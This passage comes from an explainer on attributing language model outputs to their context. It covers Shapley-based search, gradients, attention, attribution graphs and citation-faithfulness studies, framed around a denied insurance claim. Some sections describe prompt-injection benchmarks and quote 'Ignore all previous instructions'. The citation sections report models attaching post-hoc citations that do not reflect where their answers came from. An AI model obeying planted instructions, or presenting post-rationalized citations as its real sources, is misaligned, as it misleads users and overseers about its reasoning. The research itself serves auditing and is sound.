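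TracLLM is built for long contexts. The user chooses how many passages to look for, say $K = 5$. The software divides the context into a few large groups, computes a Shapley value for each, keeps the five groups with the highest values, splits each of these in two and repeats. With 200 passages, it starts with eight groups of 25, reaches single passages in the sixth round and never compares more than ten groups at once.

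Wang and colleagues added two refinements. When they average what a group adds over different orders, they use only the largest 20% of the values, because a premise like "Bob is taller than Charlie" adds nothing in orders where the premise it combines with is not yet present. They also run the search with several scoring methods and keep each passage's highest score. Both refinements help find passages that may have influenced the output, but the resulting scores no longer add up to the total effect, so they are unsuitable for measuring what share of the denial was due to the note.

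The TracLLM paper tests whether each method can find the passages responsible for an output. In the test, Llama-3.1-8B follows a malicious instruction that has been planted at five random places in a long document. Each method picks five passages, and precision in the table is the share of those that contain the instruction, across three collections of documents. The times are for the longest documents, which are stories averaging about 18,000 words.

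| Method | Precision | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 464 |
| Shapley values, 5 random orders | 0.68–0.79 | 1,043 |
| Shapley values, 20 random orders | 0.93–0.98 | 4,280 |
| ContextCite, 500 masks | 0.72–0.90 | 648 |
| Each passage tried alone | 0.94–0.98 | 5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 645 |

Leave-one-out fails here for the same reason it fails on the clause and the FAQ. Removing one copy of the instruction always leaves four others. TracLLM matches the long Shapley computation in about 11 minutes instead of more than 70. Testing each passage alone to see whether it produces the output (fifth row) does just as well in five seconds, because each planted instruction works by itself. This method works poorly when the output needs two passages together. In a test where one planted text gave Bob's favourite phrase and another told the model to output it, testing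 passages alone found 14% of the planted texts, compared with 95% for TracLLM.

Wang and colleagues also prove that TracLLM finds every responsible passage in two idealised cases: when any one passage alone is enough to produce the output, and when all of them are necessary. The denied claim fits neither case, because each piece only shifts the probability of the output.

None of these shortcuts comes with a general guarantee of accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, supply one for leave-one-out. They replace removal with a dial for each token that turns its influence down gradually, and they assume that the model is *stable*, meaning roughly that complicated interactions among many tokens contribute little. Their algorithm then estimates all the leave-one-out values to within an error of order $\varepsilon$, with probability 0.99,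 using on the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

computations. The length of the context does not appear in the formula. They also prove that, within their model of the problem, no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. The method requires the model's weights, and their experiments used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

### Testing the scores

Researchers mostly test attribution scores by removing more text. The *top-k log-probability drop* measures how far the log-probability of the output falls when someone deletes the $k$ highest-scoring pieces together:

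$$\text{Top-}k\text{-drop} = \log P(R \mid C) - \log P(R \mid C \setminus \text{top } k)$$

For the denied claim with $k = 1$, a method that puts the note first gets 1.10, and one that puts the clause first gets 0.41.

The *linear datamodeling score* evaluates all the attribution scores, not only the highest. The tester draws random masks and, for each one, adds up the scores of the pieces it keeps. The sum is the prediction of how likely the output is. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities, where 1 means a perfect ordering. With the leave-one-out scores above, the prediction is 1.28 for a context with only the note and the report, and 0.59 for one with only the clause and the report. The scores do well if the first context produces more denials than the second.

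In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' comparison, ContextCite with 32 masks on both tests matched or beat the alternatives, including scores based on the model's attention or gradients. But both tests favour methods that work by removal. No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 test, because leave-one-out ranks pieces by the quantity that the test measures. ContextCite fits its weights to random masks, and the other test, the linear datamodeling score, evaluates those weights on more random masks.

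*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a piece's influence as the effect of removing it, and on that definition the tests measure the right thing. This is a reasonable defence as long as removal gives a sensible answer. When it doesn't, the method and the test are both wrong. Suppose the context for the claim includes both the clause and the FAQ, and $k = 2$. Deleting the note and the clause has no more effect than deleting the note alone, because the FAQ still states the policy rule. Deleting the note and the report will usually have more effect, so a ranking that leaves out the policy rule entirely scores better on the test.

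The choice of test cases can hide the problem. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a page-image benchmark built by masking one region at a time and discarding ambiguous cases. This procedure kept 68% of questions whose answer appeared once on the page, but only 37% of those whose answer also appeared elsewhere. A method that fails on repeated facts will therefore look better on such a benchmark than on an insurer's files.

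Tests that use only the order of the scores also penalise methods that spread their scores over many words, because a little noise is enough to change the order of words with similar scores, according to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026). The paper makes this point to explain a mediocre result for its own method, but the effect is real.

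Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, replace the probability of the recorded output with accuracy on a task. They measure whether the top $k$ pieces are enough for the model to answer correctly, and whether it fails without them:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{A_{\text{top } k \text{ only}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}} \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{without top } k}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

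Each $A$ is the model's accuracy with the context named in the subscript, and the overall score is the square root of the product. With Llama 3 8B, when the test looked at one piece ($k = 1$), TracLLM scored 0.61, ContextCite 0.38 and AttriBoT 0.31. With three pieces ($k = 3$), ContextCite scored 0.56, TracLLM 0.53 and AttriBoT 0.43. No method came close to 1, and the best method depended on $k$. Trinh and colleagues measured these scores before fine-tuning the model on some of the same material, because a passage can score low when the model already knows its content.

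Accuracy is a good measure for trimming a context without making the answers worse, but a poor one for explaining a denial that may have been a mistake. If the insurer should have paid, removing the note makes the model more accurate, and the necessity formula then lowers the score of a method that correctly ranked the note first. The necessity test also still removes text, so repetition remains a problem.

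Other researchers compare attributions with evidence that people have marked. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It covers models that choose among fixed options without writing any text, much as a claims system sorts claims into "pay" and "deny". On 3,279 questions, its method identified the marked evidence more accurately than leave-one-out, ContextCite and seven other methods. The method predicts leave-one-out scores from signals the model already produces while deciding, so it adds only 2 to 7% to decision time. Leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long, and ContextCite with 128 masks took 68 to 88 times as long.

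But people mark the evidence that answers the question, which may not be the evidence that influenced the model. Cheng and colleagues say openly that they want the former. Their method often finds the right evidence even when the model has given the wrong answer, and they count this as a strength. If the goal is to explain the model's decision, this suggests that the method may be missing what influenced it. They also put wrong answers into the questions and found that leave-one-out then matched the marked evidence much less often. One possible reason is that the model had started to rely on something else, in which case the leave-one-out results should have changed. People marking the insurer's file would choose the clause and the report, and hardly anyone would mark the note, even though it tripled the chance of a denial. A method could therefore agree with them completely and still miss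 the note's effect.

Tests with planted text, like the TracLLM experiment, don't rely on human opinion because the tester knows what caused the output, but planted instructions tend to be blatant. ContextCite ranked a planted instruction first in more than 95% of cases. One of its failures was an instruction that changed the answer only slightly, by having the model mention 10-ball in a reply about a pool player. A note that makes an agent a little less generous is more like that instruction than like "Ignore all previous instructions".

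### Text with holes

All of these methods depend on how a model responds to text with parts removed, which may be unlike the model's usual input. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of removing "is" from "This movie is great", so that the model has to judge "This movie great". If the output changes, the cause may be the missing word or the broken grammar.

The clearest evidence that masking parts of an input can distort an explanation comes from images. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) shows that masking unimportant parts of a medical scan can push a model towards "healthy" even though the tumour is still visible. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels could make the explanations from LIME, a forerunner of ContextCite, indistinguishable from random ones. It also found that, for image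 models that process a picture as a series of patches, leaving patches out entirely instead of blacking them out greatly reduced the distortion.

Removing one retrieved passage from a language model's context leaves a shorter but still ordinary input. Removing a sentence is more of a problem because it can change the meaning of the sentences around it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the sentence about Charlie, "He" refers to John. The problem is worst when single words are removed, and with ContextCite's masks, which remove half the sentences on average.

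Another option is to replace the removed words. ReAgent, a method that *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes in its comparison, replaces each token with plausible alternatives and measures the change. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a second model to rewrite the important words, and finds that the result is normal input for the model under study. It adds that damaged input has less effect on models fine-tuned for one task, so the objection applies more strongly to general-purpose models.

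Replacing part of the input instead of deleting it still leaves a problem, because the replacement text has its own effects. *ICE* (2026) tested the same kinds of explanation with deletion and with replacement text, and the measured faithfulness differed by up to 44 percentage points. Under deletion, 18 of 56 English set-ups were "anti-faithful", meaning worse than a random choice of words. Replacement text may keep some of the original meaning and make a faithful explanation look weaker than it is. An attribution score is therefore incomplete without a statement of whether the text was deleted or what replaced it.

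The objection applies more to some of the three scores for the denied claim than to others. Most customers have no note about earlier claims, so a context without one is normal, and the fall from 0.90 to 0.30 is easy to interpret. A claim without a plumber's report is less usual. The model might be less likely to deny it because nobody has inspected the pipe, or more likely to deny it for lack of evidence, and the 0.75 combines these effects with the effect of the words "slow leak". To isolate the effect of those words, the investigator would have to keep the report and change what the plumber found.

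## What can be learned with access to the model's weights?

Anyone with a model's weights can estimate the influence of a piece of text without deleting it. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and everything it does afterwards is arithmetic on those numbers. Calculus can therefore show how much changing them slightly would change the output. An insurer that runs an open-weight model could use this method on the denied water-damage claim.

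### Gradients

The model gives "deny" a raw score, $f(x)$, before it converts scores into probabilities. The *gradient* $\partial f / \partial x_j$ is the rate at which this score changes as $x_j$, one number in the input, changes. Each token's embedding contains many such numbers, so a common way to get one score per token is to add up the absolute values of their gradients. One backward pass, which runs from the output back to the input, gives the gradients for every token at once, whereas leave-one-out needs a separate run for each token.

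The weakness of a gradient is that it describes only a tiny nudge. Suppose again that both the clause and an FAQ page state the policy rule. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ run from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and let one copy be enough:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$$

In the actual claim both inputs are 1. Lowering either one slightly leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero, and the rule seems irrelevant. *Integrated gradients* avoids this by starting from a baseline $x'$, here with both copies absent, and averaging the gradient along the straight line to the real input:

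$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

Each gradient is 1 over the first half of the line, where the sum is below 1, and 0 over the second half. Each copy therefore gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to $f(1,1) - f(0,0) = 1$.

It is unclear what baseline integrated gradients should use for text. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, start from the embedding of the end-of-text marker and move to the real text's embedding in 20 steps. The points in between are blends that match no word, so integrated gradients has a problem similar to the one with deleted text.

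### Attention weights

Each layer of a language model contains *attention heads*, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 across the text so far, and it copies in information in those proportions. If a head gave the note a weight of 0.6 just before the model wrote "deny", that would not by itself show that the note mattered, even though it looks like an explanation.

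In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with gradients, and that they could often change the weights without changing the output much, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues recount. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that whether attention weights explain an output depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to take the whole model into account.

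AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, turns the dispute into a measurement. It assumes that some heads are informative and others are not, and it learns which ones from ablations. The score of a piece of text $s_i$ is

$$\text{score}(s_i) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the piece while the model writes the output, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the learned coefficient for that head. To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples, ran 32 random ablations of each, and chose the values whose predictions correlated best with the measured effects. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. Scoring a new output then takes less than half the time of a single run.

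In one example, the model Phi-3.5-mini read a football report and wrote that a kicker had scored from 27, 21 and 25 yards. The attention head with the highest coefficient concentrated on relevant words in the report, while a plain average over all heads gave its top score to a seemingly arbitrary word. Across four sets of summarisation and question-answering tasks, AT2 did about as well as fitting a fresh regression to many ablations of each example, and better than gradients or averaged attention. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

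That last result is encouraging for an insurer, but those tasks all involve carrying facts from a text into an answer. A note about earlier claims may make an agent stricter through different attention heads. An insurer could check by ablating the note in a sample of its own claims and comparing the results with AT2's predictions. AT2 also has the same faults as ablation, because it is trained to predict the results of ablations.

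### From a sentence to the parts of the model that used it

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, return to removing one sentence at a time, but they compare the model's probabilities for every possible next token, where leave-one-out uses only the token in the record. Their method, ARC-JSD, measures the gap with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. For probabilities $P$ with the sentence and $Q$ without it,

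$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_t P_t \ln \frac{P_t}{M_t} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_t Q_t \ln \frac{Q_t}{M_t}, \qquad M_t = \frac{P_t + Q_t}{2}$$

The result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, if they don't overlap at all. For a longer output, ARC-JSD adds up the values for all its tokens. If we use the earlier figures for the one-word denial and assign all the remaining probability to "approve", the note scores 0.205, the clause 0.063 and the report 0.020. Leave-one-out ranks them in the same order. However, a sentence that made the denial less likely would also get a positive score, so an investigator has to check the direction of the effect separately.

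On three question sets, ARC-JSD picked out the sentence people had marked as evidence about 10.7% more often, on average, than ContextCite and two other methods. It needs a model run for every sentence, so on long contexts it takes more computation than ContextCite with 32 masks. As with other tests against marked evidence, a method would not score higher on this one for finding the note.

Li and colleagues need the weights for the next stage, in which they look for the parts of the model that used the top sentence. Besides attention heads, these parts include *MLP layers*, which process the information the heads have gathered at each token. The *logit lens* converts the output of one head or layer into token probabilities, as if the model ended there. ARC-JSD computes these probabilities with and without the top sentence and ranks the parts by how much the probabilities differ.

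A high rank means that a part behaves differently when the sentence is missing, but the final answer may not depend on that part. Li and colleagues therefore also altered the parts they had found and report that this reduced the number of unsupported answers. A list of heads and layers wouldn't explain the denial to the customer, but it could give a developer a starting point for stopping the agent from using claims histories.

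### When a model writes before it decides

A score that links an output directly to the input can mislead if the model wrote something in between. Suppose the insurer's agent first writes "This customer's claims need close scrutiny" and then "deny". An attribution method gives these invented shares of influence:

| Text the model wrote | From the report | From the note | From the sentence about scrutiny |
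|---|---|---|---|
| "This customer's claims need close scrutiny" | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| "deny" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Most of the influence on "deny" came through the sentence about scrutiny, which came mainly from the note. Adding this indirect influence to the direct influence gives the note $0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.66$ and the report $0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.34$. Someone who looked only at the direct influence would conclude that the report mattered twice as much as the note.

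Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, does this for texts of any length. It puts all the direct shares into a table $A$, and the total influence is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $A$ covers direct influence, $A^2$ covers routes through one intermediate piece of text, and so on. The direct shares can come from any attribution method.

To test CAGE, Walker and Ewetz mixed irrelevant sentences into arithmetic word problems and had models write out their working. In one problem, direct attribution of the final answer missed two sentences that the solution needed, while CAGE missed none. They also measured coverage, the fraction of needed sentences that received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and attribution method. With sentence removal as the attribution method on Llama 3 8B, coverage rose from 0.26 to 0.44. The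 best combination reached only 0.64, though it may be reasonable for a model to rely on some needed sentences more than others. In tests that removed the top-scoring sentences, CAGE beat direct attribution every time.

CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1, because negative values would make the calculation unstable. A sentence that supported paying the claim would disappear from the explanation. The shares would add up to 1 even if the context had barely affected the decision, so they don't measure how strong its influence was. CAGE also needs the intermediate text. If the agent reached its view of the customer in reasoning that nobody saved, the table has no row for it, and CAGE again underrates the note.

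### Tests on real failures

Most of these tests use tasks with a known source for the answer. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, took 926 failures by small open-weight models on four standard benchmarks and asked how often attribution could explain them. They explained the model's preference for the wrong token over a better one:

$$\Delta \ell = \ell(\text{wrong token}) - \ell(\text{better token})$$

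Here $\ell$ is the raw score of a token, and a difference of 1 makes the wrong token about 2.7 times as likely as the better one. In the insurer's case, the contrast would be between "denied" and "approved". This leaves out anything that raises both scores equally, such as the fact that the agent is writing about a claim. A refined form of gradient times input then divides the difference among the input tokens.

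In one case, a model had to write a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare without using commas, but it wrote "In the land of thy golden halls," with a comma at the end. The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had done little to make that comma less likely. In a larger model from the same family, the word made the comma clearly less likely.

Most results were not this clear. Only 17 to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, were suitable for analysis, mainly because in the others no single replacement token would have corrected the model's output. Among the suitable cases, attribution to the input explained most failures in following instructions, writing code and carrying out agent tasks, but it left many mathematical errors unexplained. In a closer study of 57 suitable cases, it provided no useful information in 23. If about a fifth of failures are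 suitable and attribution explains 60% of those, it explains roughly one failure in eight.

The denied claim is easier than most of these failures, because the alternative to "denied" is obvious. But Tan and colleagues counted a failure as explained when people could recognise the cause in a heatmap, which is a judgement of plausibility. Two annotators working separately agreed on only 47 to 71% of cases, and on 88% after discussing the categories. A separate check is better evidence of faithfulness. In all 60 failures checked, masking the highest-scoring tokens turned the model away from its error. This took 1.7 tokens on average, compared with 3.7 for plain gradients.

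### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* goes further and traces the steps inside the model. Single neurons are poor building blocks for this, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers with *features*, units of which only a few are active at a time and which often match a recognisable concept. Each arrow in the graph has a strength

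$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active feature $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to feature $t$. Extra "error" nodes stand for whatever the imitation gets wrong.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku using 30 million features. They gave the model the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to the answer. Because the graph describes the imitation, they tested its features on the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and replacing the Texas features with California ones made the model answer "Sacramento".

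For the denied claim, such a graph might contain a feature for suspicious customers between the note and the denial. A method that scores only the input couldn't show that. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. The method also holds the attention weights fixed, so the graphs don't explain why the model attended to one passage more than another. When Ameisen and colleagues had a model form an acronym from "The National Digital Analytics Group", the graph showed almost no influence from the word "National", probably because the word acted mainly by steering attention. If the note acted by drawing the model's attention to the exclusion clause, the graph would lead from the clause to the denial and leave out the note.

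Anthropic released software in May 2025 that builds these graphs for open-weight models. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a better way to train the features. Over 100 prompts, the method scored 0.617 on a strict measure of how much influence travels from input to output through features rather than error nodes, and 0.902 on a more lenient measure. The features still need to be interpreted. *ADAG* (2026) automates this step by grouping related parts of a graph and describing each group in words. It uses the model's own neurons, so it needs no second network.

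Automatic descriptions of attributions can introduce mistakes. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, had a model describe attribution heatmaps and compared its statements with the underlying numbers. Of the 204 statements, 181 passed this check.

### Sanity checks and an impossibility theorem

A heatmap can look sensible and still have little to do with what a model learned. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing the weights of trained image models with random numbers, which should completely change any explanation of what the model learned. Plain gradients did change, but the maps from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, stayed much the same. Walker and Ewetz cite guided backpropagation as a precedent for discarding negative scores, so CAGE should get the same test. An insurer with the weights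 could run the test on any explanation method it plans to use.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit on methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. A method is linear if it scores each input as if it were alone when the model only adds up separate effects of its inputs. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, both have these properties.

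The trouble is easiest to see with a single input, such as a repair estimate of £1,400 and a baseline of £0. Completeness then fixes the score at $f(1400) - f(0)$, whatever happens in between. Take three models in which this difference is 1:

| How the denial score behaves | Attribution | Would a slightly lower estimate have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1 up to £500, then stays level | 1 | No |
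| Rises steadily to £1,400 and beyond | 1 | Yes |
| Rises by 2 up to £1,000, then falls | 1 | No, it would have hurt |

The customer's question has three different answers, but the attribution is the same each time. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen with any number of inputs. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether a model responds to a change in one input. Let *sensitivity* be the chance of correctly detecting a response and *specificity* the chance of correctly reporting that there is none, each for the least favourable model. Then

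$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

and tossing a coin achieves 1 as well.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes being considered. Second, the family of possible models must be able to combine any behaviour near the actual input with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere, as reasonably sized neural networks can.

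This is a worst-case result, and training might produce only well-behaved models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this possibility on small networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. None of these networks was a language model, so how badly the problem affects a claims agent is an open question.

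Several approaches avoid the theorem's limits. Plain gradients correctly describe sufficiently small changes, and all the methods work if the model is linear. The theorem also doesn't cover Shapley values for whole passages, because a passage is either present or absent rather than varying continuously. The most general approach is to make the change in question and rerun the model as often as necessary. In one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples, with ten inputs and a limit on how steeply the model can respond, about 20,000 runs detect a response more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. Finding out whether the customer would have been paid without the note takes far fewer runs, because there is only one change to test.

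According to a second theorem, in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), when two inputs carry nearly the same information, no ranking of inputs can order every pair, reflect the model faithfully and stay the same across equally good models. One version of the insurer's model might rely on the clause and the next on the FAQ page. A faithful ranking would then have to change, even if both versions decided every claim the same way.

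## Does a citation show which document the answer came from?

Many readers of an AI system's answer see citations, but few see attribution scores. The insurer's denial letter states that the policy excludes gradual leaks and cites clause 4.2. The customer can read the clause to check for *citation support*, meaning that the clause backs up the statement. But the customer cannot tell from the clause whether the model relied on it when writing the statement.

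### Support and reliance

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call these two properties citation correctness and citation faithfulness in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from retrieved documents.) They define a citation as faithful if the cited document was in the context, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

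Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One document in the context states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's night-life. A model that takes the answer from the first document and cites it has cited faithfully. But the model probably learned this fact in training, so it could also write "Berlin" from memory and then cite the first document because it agrees. That citation would be a post-rationalization, but the output would be identical and the citation would pass any check of support. If the model merely matched the word "Berlin", it might cite the night-life document instead, an error that a careful reader could at least notice.

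Some systems write the whole answer before searching for sources to cite. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, because a document retrieved after the answer was written cannot have influenced it.

A faithful citation can also mislead the customer about the decision. The sentence "The policy excludes gradual leaks" probably came from clause 4.2, so its citation is faithful. But the decision to deny the claim is a separate output, which may have rested on the note about earlier claims. No sentence in the letter is about the note, so none would cite it.

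Automatic citation checkers mostly use a second model to test whether the cited passage implies the sentence. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tried such checkers on answers drawn from the retrieved passages and answers drawn from the model's training. The checkers told the two apart no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the model citing passages that agree with what it answered from memory. But they had identified the answers from memory by changing a fact in the passages, so the passages contradicted those answers, and a good checker should have detected that. The result is better evidence that the checkers miss altered numbers than for their explanation. Their broader point doesn't depend on the experiment, because when a passage does agree with an answer, no test of agreement can show whether the model used the passage.

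### The planting test

If a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text elsewhere in the context should not move it, as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues built a test on this idea, and Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it with better controls. It has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
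2. The experimenter copies a few words from a cited sentence and pastes them at the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage in its context, and the experimenter checks whether the sentence now cites that passage.

In one case, Khan and Bhuyan asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the context.

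The original test used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. When Wallat and colleagues planted words in a random document, the model cited it for the copied statement in 12% of cases. The figure was 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

These percentages are hard to interpret. Command R+ can cite several documents for the same phrase, so it may sometimes have kept the original citation and added the altered document. The percentages also leave out reruns in which the original statement did not reappear. Most importantly, the experiment had no control run without the planted words.

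### What the control changed

Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so a new citation had to replace the old one. They planted the four consecutive words of the sentence that had the most letters in total, and they measured the effect of planting as a difference:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

In the main version of the test, they planted the words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. The control rate in this version is zero by construction, because removing the planted words restores the original context. The model always chose the most probable token, so it would repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage.

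The control mattered much more when Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. After planting, 79 to 90% of the new answers cited this passage somewhere. Without the planted words the figure was 100%, because they had selected passages that the answer already cited. Planting therefore lowered the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points, so the high rate after planting was not evidence of post-rationalization. When they counted only citations on the sentence they had copied from, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points, though only one dataset had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

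In a third version, they replaced an uncited passage with one from an unrelated question and planted the words in it. Without the planted words, the models cited the unrelated passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to find correct answers makes its citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it. The training rewarded the agents when their final answer matched a reference answer. Since all four models share the same base, differences between them should reflect the later training. Each model received the same five passages per question, and the agents could not run searches. The table shows the percentage of citations that moved to the altered passage in the main version of the test.

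| Dataset | Passages from | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Training on correct answers brought no detectable improvement. R-Search did worse than the base model on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, at 3.0 points. Khan and Bhuyan attribute this to rewards that did not depend on whether the citations were correct.

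The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. On NQ and HAGRID, a drop that large would roughly halve the base model's rate, so the study could have missed a smaller improvement. On RAGTruth, the base model's rate was too low to fall by 7 points. The format of the test may also have affected the agents, which had learned to search repeatedly before answering. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, and its rate covers only the questions it answered.

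### What a moved citation means

The planting test measures how often a few planted words can move a citation. This rate could be higher or lower than the share of all citations that are unfaithful. It could be lower because a model that answers "Berlin" from memory and cites the right document passes the test if its citation doesn't change, even though the answer didn't come from that document. It could be higher because a citation that moves may have been faithful before the words were planted. The model in the Joker example may have taken the answer from the article about Ledger both times, in which case only its second citation was wrong.

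The planted words may also give the model a reason to cite the passage. The cartoon summary already mentioned the Joker, and after the planting it ended with "Heath Ledger plays the". Khan and Bhuyan concede that a model told to answer from the passages might be following instructions when it cites one that contains the words of its answer. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies. They also planted the words only at the end of a passage, and that position may itself make a citation more likely.

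The results also cover only models of one size from one family, working with fixed passages. Even for a single model, the rate varied fivefold between datasets. A claims agent that cites policy clauses could have a rate well outside this range.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model for the cause of this behaviour. They asked Llama-3.1-8B for the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other and measured how much this changed the model's preference for starting a citation. Copying an early signal at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation, even though the wording of the question was the same in both runs. The signal seems to mark that the name also appears in the document.

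The signals at the answer mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. They conclude that the model may decide whether to cite through a separate process that runs in parallel with answering and relies heavily on matching names. This would help explain why four planted words can move a citation. But they did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't show that the two processes are separate. They also studied only one model, with one document at a time.

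### Citations in deep-research reports

*Deep-research* systems search the web, often with several agents, and write long reports with citations. These citations often fail the simpler test of whether the cited source supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if it passes this test, so the share of faithful citations can be no higher than the share of supported ones.

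In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94 to 100% of links worked and 81 to 96% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims. A reader who clicks a link and skims the page will usually be reassured, even when the page doesn't contain the figure given in the report.

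As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, letting the models search more, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble combining facts from so many sources. Their scoring may exaggerate the problem, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence without one, even though the citation may apply only to the last sentence. Both companies have since released several newer models, which may do better.

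Support also depends on how much of each source the model receives. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) gave a small model 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400, and the share of cited claims that were supported rose from 45% to 58%. With the longer extracts, the share was the same whether the sources were the right papers for the question or the ones a search had found. Chaganti calls this measure of support "faithfulness", a term whose meaning varies between studies.

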